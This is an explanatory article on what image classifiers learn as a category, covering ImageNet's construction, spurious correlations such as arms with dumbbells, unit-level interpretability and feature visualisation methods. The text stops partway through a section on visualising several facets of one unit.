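# What image classifiers encode as a category and how the training data shapes it

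## How a classifier is trained and how it scores a class

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "hummingbird" or "dumbbell". Engineers collect photographs that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. The trained network separates dumbbells from everything else on the list using a rule learned from these examples, not a description someone wrote. That rule is its learned category, and it can differ from what people mean by "dumbbell".

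In *Inceptionism*, a June 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka showed pictures they had generated from trained networks. They started with random noise and adjusted it to raise the network's score for a chosen label. The pictures for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with a muscular arm attached.

The three engineers only guessed at the cause: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it." They did not identify the network's training photographs or report how often arms appeared in them. The generated pictures are fairly good evidence that something arm-like raised the network's score for "dumbbell", but much weaker evidence of why. Judging the guess requires some knowledge of how a network computes a score from pixels and how training changes the numbers used in that computation.

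### From pixels to features

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network, the dominant design for image recognition through the 2010s, processes this grid in layers. In the first layer, a small filter, perhaps 7 by 7 pixels, sits over one corner of the image, multiplies each number beneath it by a weight and adds up the products. If the total is negative, the filter outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the total. The filter then moves along and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole image. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, so it produces a stack of maps, which the next layer's filters take as input. Each filter is one feature detector, or unit (also called a "channel"). The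 number it outputs is its activation, and a higher activation means a stronger response.

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, a useful case because it belongs to the Inception family of networks, from which the 2015 blog post took its title. GoogLeNet has 22 layers with adjustable weights. The first applies 64 filters, moving two pixels at a time, turning the photograph into 64 maps of 112 by 112 numbers. Most of the later layers belong to modules that run filters of several sizes side by side and stack their outputs. Between some modules, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. The maps get smaller and more numerous through the network, ending with 1,024 maps of 7 by 7. The network then averages the 49 numbers in each map, which leaves 1,024 numbers for the whole photograph.

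Those 1,024 numbers are the penultimate features, and the final layer computes every class score from them alone. The averaging preserves how strongly each pattern appeared overall but discards where it appeared. In the dumbbell case, if one unit responds to arms and another to metal weights, the final layer receives both activations but no information about which is the object and which is its surroundings.

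Vision transformers compute the penultimate features differently. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224-by-224 photograph becomes 196 patches. It converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds numbers that encode the patch's position. It also adds one extra vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, using weights computed from the vectors. A patch showing a hand can therefore affect a patch showing metal in the first layer, however far apart they are. After the last layer, the class token's vector serves as the penultimate features.

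The two designs differ in how much knowledge of images is built in before training. Every layer of a convolutional network is built to treat neighbouring pixels as related and to treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs. A vision transformer has very little of this structure and must learn nearly all spatial relations from the training photographs. When trained on only the 1.3 million photographs in the standard ImageNet set, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on sets of 14 million to 300 million images, the transformers matched or beat the convolutional networks.

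### From features to a class score

In both designs the last step is a simple sum. Write φ(x) for the vector of penultimate features of photograph x. Each class k has its own vector of weights w_k, one weight per feature, and a constant b_k. The raw score of the class, called its logit, is

f_k(x) = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

where the dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the products. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, start their analysis of ImageNet classifiers from this formula, because it splits the score into separate contributions. Feature j adds exactly w_kj × φ(x)_j to the logit, whatever the other features do.

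Logits can be any size, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities the network applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all classes:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Suppose a network has three classes and three features in its penultimate layer, which respond to round metal weights, a bare arm and a long bar. In this invented example, a photograph of an arm lifting a dumbbell gives the activations φ(x) = (2, 1, 0).

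| Class | Weights (round weights, arm, long bar) | Constant | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dumbbell | (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.71 |
| barbell | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.26 |
| punching bag | (−1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The metal weights add 2 to the dumbbell logit and the arm adds 1. Erasing the arm changes the activations to (2, 0, 0). Dumbbell and barbell then tie with a logit of 2 each, and the probability of "dumbbell" falls from 0.71 to 0.49. This toy network had scored dumbbell above barbell because of the arm, which is part of neither object.

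*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as how likely each class is given that evidence. A class's probability can rise with no new evidence for it. If the barbell's logit in the first photograph fell from 2 to 0, the probability of "dumbbell" would rise to 0.91 while its own logit stayed at 3. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman maximised the logit rather than the probability when they generated pictures of ImageNet classes in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), two years before the Google post.

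### What training changes

Before training, the weights are random and so are the predictions. To improve them the procedure needs a measure of error, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label:

L = −ln p_y(x)

where y is the label that came with the photograph. For the arm and dumbbell above, the loss is −ln 0.71, or about 0.35. Had the network given "dumbbell" a probability of only 0.05, the loss would have been about 3.0. It reaches zero only if the network puts all its probability on the given label.

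Training shows the network a batch of photographs, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. For the weights of the final layer the rule is short enough to write out:

change in w_k = η × (t_k − p_k) × φ(x)

Here t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, and η is a small number that sets the step size. With η = 0.1, a step on the example photograph raises the dumbbell class's weight on round metal by 0.059 and its weight on the arm by 0.029. It lowers the barbell class's weights on the same features by 0.052 and 0.026.

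The arm's weight went up because the arm unit was active in a photograph with the label "dumbbell". The rule contains no term for whether an arm is part of a dumbbell. Other photographs can lower the weight again, such as one of a bare arm next to a punching bag, where the correct value of t_k for the dumbbell class is 0. Over the whole training set, the weight moves towards the value where these increases and decreases balance, which depends on how often arms appear with dumbbells compared with everything else on the list. The same error signal also travels back through the earlier layers and adjusts their weights, so the photographs influence whether the network develops an arm unit at all.

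Not every accompaniment ends up in the category, because the factor (t_k − p_k) shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident and correct. If the network could already classify every photograph confidently and correctly from the round metal weights on a short bar, using the arm as well would reduce the error very little. How much weight an accompaniment gets therefore depends partly on which other features are available and how easily the network learns them.

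### Where the photographs came from

Most of the classifiers that researchers have examined in this way were trained on ImageNet. Its makers started with WordNet, an English database that groups words with the same meaning into sets of synonyms (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Starting from meanings instead of words resolves some ambiguities. For example, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are separate classes.

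For each meaning, the makers sent the synonyms to several image search engines. Search engines return only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the makers added words for the broader category to the queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to decide whether each picture contained the object, given a definition and a link to Wikipedia. Several workers voted on each picture, with more votes for categories that people found hard to tell apart, and the makers kept a picture only if a convincing majority said yes. The workers confirmed or rejected the proposed label without being shown alternatives, which matters for the label errors that later reviewers found.

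By August 2014 the full ImageNet database held about 14.2 million pictures under 21,841 meanings. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to the smaller set for the 2012 edition of an annual recognition contest. That set has 1,000 classes, including "dumbbell", and 1,281,167 training photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 for each class. Every photograph has exactly one label.

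Russakovsky and colleagues report that the labels are very accurate by the standard the workers applied, which was only whether the object is present. They checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures by hand and found five errors. Because the makers wanted variety, the instructions encouraged workers to accept pictures no matter how cluttered the scene or how hidden the object. A photograph of a weightlifter in mid-curl is therefore correctly labelled "dumbbell", but the label doesn't indicate which pixels show the dumbbell. In the contest's validation set, a labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture's area on average, which usually leaves plenty of room for other things.

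The something else is often a person. Only three of the contest's classes are kinds of people, according to *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020), but *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) found at least one face in 243,198 of the contest's pictures, or 17%. In 106 of the 1,000 classes, more than half the pictures include a face. Clothing and musical instruments often appear with people, while birds and insects rarely do. These counts cover only faces, so they would miss a picture cropped to a forearm and a dumbbell.

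Neuhaus and colleagues later tested the dumbbell class directly. They searched a separate collection of nine million photographs for pictures that showed a suspected accompaniment without the object itself. The supplement to *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) lists "athlete" as the accompaniment for "dumbbell". The researchers kept 75 pictures. Two people confirmed that each showed an athlete and no dumbbell, and at least two of four ImageNet classifiers had labelled each one "dumbbell". Because the pictures were selected partly for this error, the result does not measure how often classifiers make this mistake with pictures of athletes. It does show that an athlete alone can be enough to produce the label "dumbbell", which fits the Google engineers' guess but does not confirm it for their network.

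Newer systems seem less affected, at least for dumbbells. *SpurLens* (2025) ran a related test on five models that handle both images and text, using the same 100 classes as Neuhaus and colleagues. A language model proposed 32 things that might appear alongside each class, and the test compared accuracy on pictures with and without each one. For dumbbells, the largest gaps ran from 6 to 12.7 percentage points, for items such as a kettlebell, a yoga block and a fitness tracker. These gaps probably overstate the effect somewhat, because each is the largest of many comparisons, and with only 50 pictures on each side, 6 points is about three pictures. The largest gap was for the fitness tracker, which is at least suggestive because people wear it on the wrist.

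The dictionary meaning of "dumbbell" was thus used at two points, to choose the search terms and to tell the workers what to confirm. The network received only pixels and a class number, and its training loss rewarded any feature that helped predict that number in this sample. Several rules could fit the same photographs about equally well, such as a short bar with weights at each end, or that bar together with the arm that lifts it. The photographs determine which rules fit well enough, and the training procedure, including the network's design, determines which of those the network learns. Finding out what a classifier has learned as "dumbbell" therefore requires examining the network and the photographs, not just the meaning of the word.

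## What individual units respond to

Researchers have mapped GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, in more detail than almost any other image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours studying its units one at a time, and argued that a typical unit responds to something a person can describe. Other researchers disputed this, some because they thought such networks relied mainly on texture, and others because they thought units with an obvious meaning mattered less than units without one.

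### From edges to objects

InceptionV1 starts with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine modules named mixed3a to mixed5b. Units in the first layer respond mostly to edges at a particular angle or to a contrast between two colours. By the third layer, some units respond to longer lines, tiny curves and corners. Some units in mixed3a respond to small circles, and others to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. Units in mixed3b respond to larger curves, object boundaries and fur, and a few respond roughly to eyes and small heads.

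The curve units are the best-tested case. Each responds to a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues tested them on ImageNet photographs, drawn curves and images generated by optimisation. When they rotated a photograph, one unit's response fell as that of the unit for the next orientation rose.

The researchers also worked out from the weights how curve units detect curves. A curve unit in mixed3b gets much of its input from simpler curve units in the layer before, through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, and the positive weights in that grid also lie along a curve. When the researchers set the weights by hand to follow this account, the resulting units behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence for the account, since a wrong one would probably have produced units that behaved differently, but it doesn't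 rule out a rare second pattern that also excites a curve unit.

Later layers are harder to describe one unit at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) took one million ImageNet photographs, recorded all of a layer's activations at one position in each, and grouped similar combinations. In mixed4c, the groups corresponded to things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water. In mixed5b, the last module, they were much closer to the classes. For example, mixed4c had separate groups for sand and water, both of which raised the score for "sandbar", while mixed5b had a single group that combined them.

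The classes "fireboat" and "streetcar" share some of their evidence. In layer mixed4d, the main evidence for "fireboat" came from windows, a crane and water, but the windows were even stronger evidence for "streetcar". The combination of windows, crane and water separated the two classes.

### How a car detector and a dog-head detector work

One unit in mixed4c responds to cars. Its strongest connections come from units in the previous module that respond to windows and wheels. It is also sensitive to the rough layout of these parts, since windows raise its activation when they appear in the upper part of the area it covers, and wheels do so in the lower part.

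The units that detect dog heads form a longer chain across four layers. In three of these layers, one set of units responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set responds to heads facing right. Each set has negative weights on the other, so a strong response to a left-facing head suppresses the units for right-facing heads. Some units respond to a head joined to a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. In the last step, a unit with positive weights on both sets responds to a dog's head facing either way.

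Olah and colleagues found this surprising because a cruder solution was possible, in which a unit responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also noted that some connections bypass the left and right pathways, so the mirrored sets are only part of the mechanism.

The training labels probably explain why so much of the network concerns dogs. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog classes, so units that distinguish one dog from another greatly reduce the training loss. It is less clear how far other networks contain the same circuits. *Curve Detectors* reports curve units in every vision model the team examined in detail, but Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for shared features across networks anecdotal, and it covered only simple features.

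### Naming units automatically

Studying units by hand is slow, and two people may describe the same unit differently. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judge with a measurement. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect pictures in which people have already marked what is where. The researchers merged several existing datasets into one, called Broden, with labels for about 1,200 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.
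2. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation at each position. Find the threshold T_k that unit k exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled picture and mark the positions above the threshold. This gives a mask M_k(x) for each picture x.
4. Compare the mask with the region L_c(x) that people labelled as concept c, and add up the results over the pictures.

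The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the area that they cover together, known as intersection over union:

IoU_k,c = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The unit takes the name of its highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, because a mask and a labelled region of the same size would need to share only about 8% of their area to pass. However, the threshold in step 2 limits how high a score can go. If a concept covered 5% of all positions, a unit that marked only 0.5% could not score above 0.1, even if every marked position was correct.

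To check the names, the researchers used a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise places. For each unit, they showed Mechanical Turk workers 15 pictures with the unit's most active patches highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the same work, splits the results by type of concept. In the table, a unit counts as nameable by people if workers accepted a description written by another person.

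| Layer | Units | People could name | Of these, colour or texture | Of these, part or object | Automatic name accepted, as a share of nameable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 98 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 108 | 122 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 91 | 144 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 35 | 130 | 71% |

People could name about three quarters of the units in the last convolutional layer, and the automatic method gave an acceptable name to a little over half of all units there. The shift from colours and textures to parts and objects matches what was found in InceptionV1. Some of the method's failures occur because it can only assign labels from Broden. It labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

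In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised version of the method to VGG-16, a deeper network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They raised the share of marked positions to 1% and replaced human labels with those from a segmentation program, which labels the regions of a picture automatically. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

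One of those units responded to airplanes, although the training labels included only scenes such as "airfield" and "runway". Its overlap score was only 0.09, but a simple threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A unit with a low overlap score can therefore still be a fairly good detector. Some of the mismatch may also come from the segmentation program, which was quite inaccurate at outlining objects.

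The task a network is trained on affects which units it develops. In the 2017 comparisons, networks trained on scenes developed units for more distinct concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs developed almost no colour units, because its input contained no colour.

### Units with several meanings

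Unit 55 in mixed4e is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* found that it responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and Olah and colleagues added cat legs to the list. They concluded that the unit does not respond to some subtle property that cats and cars share, because the images generated for it contain distinct eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) supports this reading. It removed connections until only those needed for a unit's response to particular pictures remained, and showed how separate small subnetworks combine to produce a polysemantic unit.

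Mixed4c contains a car unit, but the next module has no car unit as clean. The network instead passes the car signal to several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units.

Two units can carry three features. Suppose a cat raises unit A to 1, a dog raises unit B to 1, and a car raises both to 1. A later unit could add A and B, subtract 1, and output zero for any negative total. It would give 1 for a car and 0 for a cat or a dog alone, but it would also wrongly give 1 for a cat beside a dog. The arrangement causes few errors as long as the features that share a set of units seldom appear together.

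In this example, "car" corresponds to the combination (1, 1) rather than to either unit alone. This combination is a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. A space with n axes has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. If networks use such directions, a search that examines one unit at a time will miss some features and mix up others. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) accordingly counts directions as units, alongside single neurons and channels.

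Bau, Zhou and colleagues took the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated the axes at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old units. The rotation loses no information, and a network retrained on the rotated activations was almost as accurate (51.7% against 51.9%). But the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. Single units are therefore much easier to match to a concept than random mixtures, though the experiment doesn't show whether well-chosen mixtures would be easier still.

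### Finding better directions with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network used to search for such mixtures. It learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list, without labels for what the directions should mean.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, which identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last stage has 768 units at each of 49 positions, so every photograph supplies 49 vectors of 768 numbers. For each vector a, the autoencoder computes 8,192 new activations z and then tries to rebuild the original from them:

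z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of W_dec are the directions, and z gives the amount of each. Training minimises

L = MSE(â, a) + λ × mean(|z|)

The first term is the average squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second penalises large activations, which pushes most of the 8,192 numbers to zero, and λ (here 0.01) sets the weight of this penalty. The rebuilt vectors kept 99.8% of the variance in the originals, which shows that the list of directions is complete enough but not that any of the directions is meaningful.

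Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that most activated each of 100 strongly active features. Some features had clear themes, such as the struts between a biplane's wings or the cabin windows of airliners. Others were mixed: one responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s and sometimes to the engine region, and another to the fairings under a wing and various parts of the fuselage. The location is also coarse, because each of the 49 positions corresponds to a large patch of the image.

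The method has filled some gaps left by the unit-by-unit work on InceptionV1. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the first five layers and found features for curve orientations that no single unit covered. One unit in mixed3b had puzzled earlier researchers because it responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the third feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the third was mostly an artefact of the method. Gorton described the work as a very early report and gave examples rather than a systematic count.

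Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the middle modules, mixed4a to mixed4e, with autoencoders that keep only the 32 largest activations for each vector instead of using the penalty. Each autoencoder learned 16 directions for every unit in its module and was trained on about a billion vectors. Bozoukov traced features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b into a single animal feature in mixed4c, and from there to features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs in mixed4d. This joining of left and right resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues had found in single units.

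The names given to features remain a weak point. Bozoukov describes the middle feature in that chain as animal faces in one place and as animals near the bottom of the picture in another. Scores meant to measure whether a feature has a single meaning don't fully settle such questions. One common score uses a separate model to rate how alike the pictures a feature responds to are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out that some of these models rate pictures in general as more alike than others do, so the score depends partly on which model is used.

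### How many units carry a class

A unit that responds to snow may have no effect on whether the network recognises a ski resort. Researchers test this by setting units' outputs to zero, which is called ablation, and measuring the change in accuracy.

For each class in their scene network, Bau, Zhu and colleagues ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy on that class fell when each unit was switched off alone. For "ski resort", the top four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The intact network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell to 64.0% without those four units and to 53.5% without the top 20. When the researchers kept the top 20 and switched off the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%. Results were similar across classes. Removing a class's top 20 units left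 an average accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

About 4% of the units in that layer account for most of the network's ability to recognize any one scene. The same units can also help it recognize other scenes, since snow and trees appear in many kinds of scene. Units that mattered to many classes tended to match named concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none.

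*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) had found the same pattern in AlexNet. Switching off a unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. This helped resolve a dispute with Morcos and colleagues, who had reported earlier in 2018 that units selective for one class were no more important to a network than other units, and had questioned whether studying them was worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result for overall accuracy but showed that the average hides the effect on individual classes, since a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points.

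Most of these figures come from scene classifiers, and scene classes may depend on separate objects more than object classes do. But the version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet also had units shared between classes. One responded to lettering on a white background, and switching it off reduced accuracy most for "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle".

A unit's weights indicate its importance to some extent, even without ablation. Zhou and colleagues found that removing units with larger total weights caused more damage. Weight size is a poor guide to the importance of single connections, however. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the largest 10% of weights in several networks with the 10% that most affected accuracy. The two sets overlapped by about 25% at most, where chance would give 10%.

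Ablation is hard to interpret when a unit is polysemantic. Switching off unit 55 would remove signals for both cats and cars, so it would be unclear which signal an affected class had depended on. Removing one sparse feature at a time should separate the signals better. Sharma tried this with eight of the aircraft features, chosen for being easy to interpret, and compared the effect with removing a random feature and with rebuilding the activations unchanged. In a second test, Sharma blurred the matching patch of the photograph. Sharma concluded that the evidence for an aircraft type was often spread over several features and several parts of the picture. Eight hand-picked features from one network are a small sample, but the result suggests that a class seldom depends on just one feature, even when the features are cleaner.

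## How feature visualisation draws what a unit prefers

The dumbbells with arms in Google's 2015 post came from feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation. The technique generates an image that maximises the score of a chosen unit, direction or class. Without an added rule about what an image should look like, it mostly produces noise. Every usable version includes some such rule, so part of each picture comes from the rule rather than from the network.

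### The algorithm and its objectives

Training keeps the photographs fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels:

1. Start with an image x of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute the objective a(x), such as a unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every number in the image, how much a(x) would change if that number rose slightly.
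4. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises a(x): x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, this finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. A very different image might score higher. The researcher chooses the step size η and the number of steps.

The choice of objective determines what the picture is about.

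| Target | Quantity to maximise | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| A unit at one position | One number in the unit's map | The unit's pattern at that position |
| A unit over the whole image | All the numbers in its map together | The unit's pattern, repeated everywhere |
| A class's logit | f_k(x) | Evidence for the class |
| A class's probability | p_k(x) | Evidence for the class, or less evidence for its rivals |

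The rivals enter through the softmax function. The gradient of the logarithm of the probability is

∂ ln p_k/∂x = (1 − p_k) ∂f_k/∂x − Σ_{j≠k} p_j ∂f_j/∂x

In the invented example of an arm lifting a dumbbell, the probabilities were 0.71 for "dumbbell", 0.26 for "barbell" and 0.04 for "punching bag". An optimisation step would give the dumbbell logit a weight of 0.29 and the barbell logit a weight of −0.26, so erasing signs of a barbell would count almost as much as adding signs of a dumbbell.

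*Feature Visualization* reports that maximising logits gave better pictures, but gives another possible reason for this, which is that the softmax function is harder to optimise through. The formula gives this some support, since all its weights shrink towards zero as p_k approaches 1.

### Why plain optimisation produces noise

The algorithm, run exactly as written, raises the activation but fills the image with fine, meaningless speckle. Tuning the step size doesn't remove the speckle. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same problem in images optimised for directions that represent concepts.

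One reason is the number of pixel values. An activation can rise a lot if each of 150,528 values moves a little in the right direction, and the combined change need not look like anything. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) argue similarly in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that the set of possible images is so vast that many satisfy the objective without being recognisable. The speckle seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong label.

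The design of convolutional networks adds to the problem. When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter and the rest fall under one. The gradient tends to be larger where the positions overlap, which gives it a checkerboard pattern, and each step copies some of that pattern into the image. Pooling has a similar effect. *Feature Visualization* treats this as an important but incomplete explanation.

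The speckle does excite the unit, but photographs almost never contain it. Such images mostly show the quirks of one network, and *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) notes that they transfer poorly to other models.

### Constraints on the image

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty from the objective:

x* = argmax_x [a(x) − λ R(x)]

R(x) measures how unnatural the image is by some simple standard, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is large for speckle and small for smooth areas. Blurring the image slightly at each step works much like a penalty that grows with frequency, which is how rapidly brightness changes across the image.

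Edges, fur and fine stripes also involve rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, so these penalties remove some real evidence along with the noise. The picture drawn for a fur detector may be smoother than the image that excites the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues found that total variation kept edges sharper than blurring did. *SALVE* (2025) still used penalties, combining total variation with a penalty on large pixel values to draw features from a sparse autoencoder.

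Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. Moving the image by a pixel removes the effect of speckle that depends on exact alignment with the filters, but not the effect of an eye or a wheel. In *Feature Visualization*, each of 2,560 steps shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The picture then shows only patterns that still activate the unit after such changes, even if the unit responds more strongly to a pattern in an exact position.

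Nguyen and colleagues got crisp images by using random shifts, but the colours were odd and fragments repeated, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. The fragments repeat because each step strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new ones. The team reduced the repetition by giving pixels near the centre more steps than pixels near the edge. This method is therefore part of the reason such pictures show a single object in the middle.

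*Feature Visualization* also changes which numbers the algorithm adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad, gradual ones to very fine ones, and the Fourier transform F converts pixels into waves. The algorithm adjusts a list of wave coefficients z and computes the image from them:

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

The factor w, which multiplies each wave, is large for broad waves and small for fine ones because broad waves carry most of the energy in photographs. A step of a given size therefore changes broad shapes much more than speckle. The method treats colour similarly, using colour correlations measured in the training photographs.

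Building the image from waves doesn't, in principle, change which image scores highest, because waves can still form any image. But it changes the path of the search, and so which local maximum the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it. It probably does steer it, because it seemed to reduce speckle even without the other remedies. So some of the broad shapes and natural colours in these pictures may reflect photographs in general rather than what the unit prefers.

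*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) gets a similar effect by building the image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels. The power in a resulting image fell roughly with the inverse square of spatial frequency, as it does in photographs.

A much stronger constraint is to search only among images that a second network, called a generator, can produce. The generator is trained on photographs to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image, and the algorithm adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. The resulting pictures are the most lifelike but also the hardest to interpret. If a dumbbell appeared with an arm, the arm could come from the classifier or from the generator, whose training photographs may also show arms with dumbbells.

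### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted to produce natural-looking images from large networks without a generator. To show how the Fourier method fails, they first used it to generate ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer. Fine waves carried much more energy in these images than in photographs.

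Their own method, MACO, takes away that freedom. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes r at their average over ImageNet and adjusts only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the search can still produce recognisable images. MACO also needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, while the Fourier method used ten in the same tests.

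Fel and colleagues checked whether six other classifiers recognised the pictures. When the pictures came from a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, the six assigned the intended class to 82–97% of MACO's pictures and 20–64% of the Fourier ones. When they came from a vision transformer, the ranges were 48–84% for MACO and 25–62% for Fourier. So MACO's pictures contain more of what classifiers in general treat as evidence for a class.

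The images that were more natural excited the network less. On another vision transformer, the average logit was 5.1 with MACO's crops and noise and 11.7 without them. Every MACO image also has the same mix of coarse and fine waves, whether the unit prefers plain sky or wire mesh. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from the natural spectrum. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which modifies real photographs to excite a unit more, found MACO slightly noisier and lower in contrast than the Fourier method for that purpose.

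The choice of what to maximise can matter more than the constraints on the image. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to draw the six features that contributed most to a prediction, then ran the picture back through the classifier. When the classifier was a vision transformer, it gave the picture the original class only 11% of the time with raw features, but 99% of the time with features from a sparse autoencoder. For a convolutional ResNet-50, the rates were 92% with raw features and 83% with the autoencoder. This suggests that single units in vision transformers are poor targets for visualisation, perhaps because each mixes several features.

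### One unit, several kinds of picture

A single picture can also mislead by leaving things out. Nguyen and colleagues studied the output unit for the "grocery store" class in a version of AlexNet. Photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit, a cashier, or the front of the building from the car park. These visually different kinds of image all excite the same unit, and each is called a facet. When the algorithm starts from noise, it may draw fragments of several facets at once, with a jumble of colours and scales.

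To separate them, the researchers changed the starting image:

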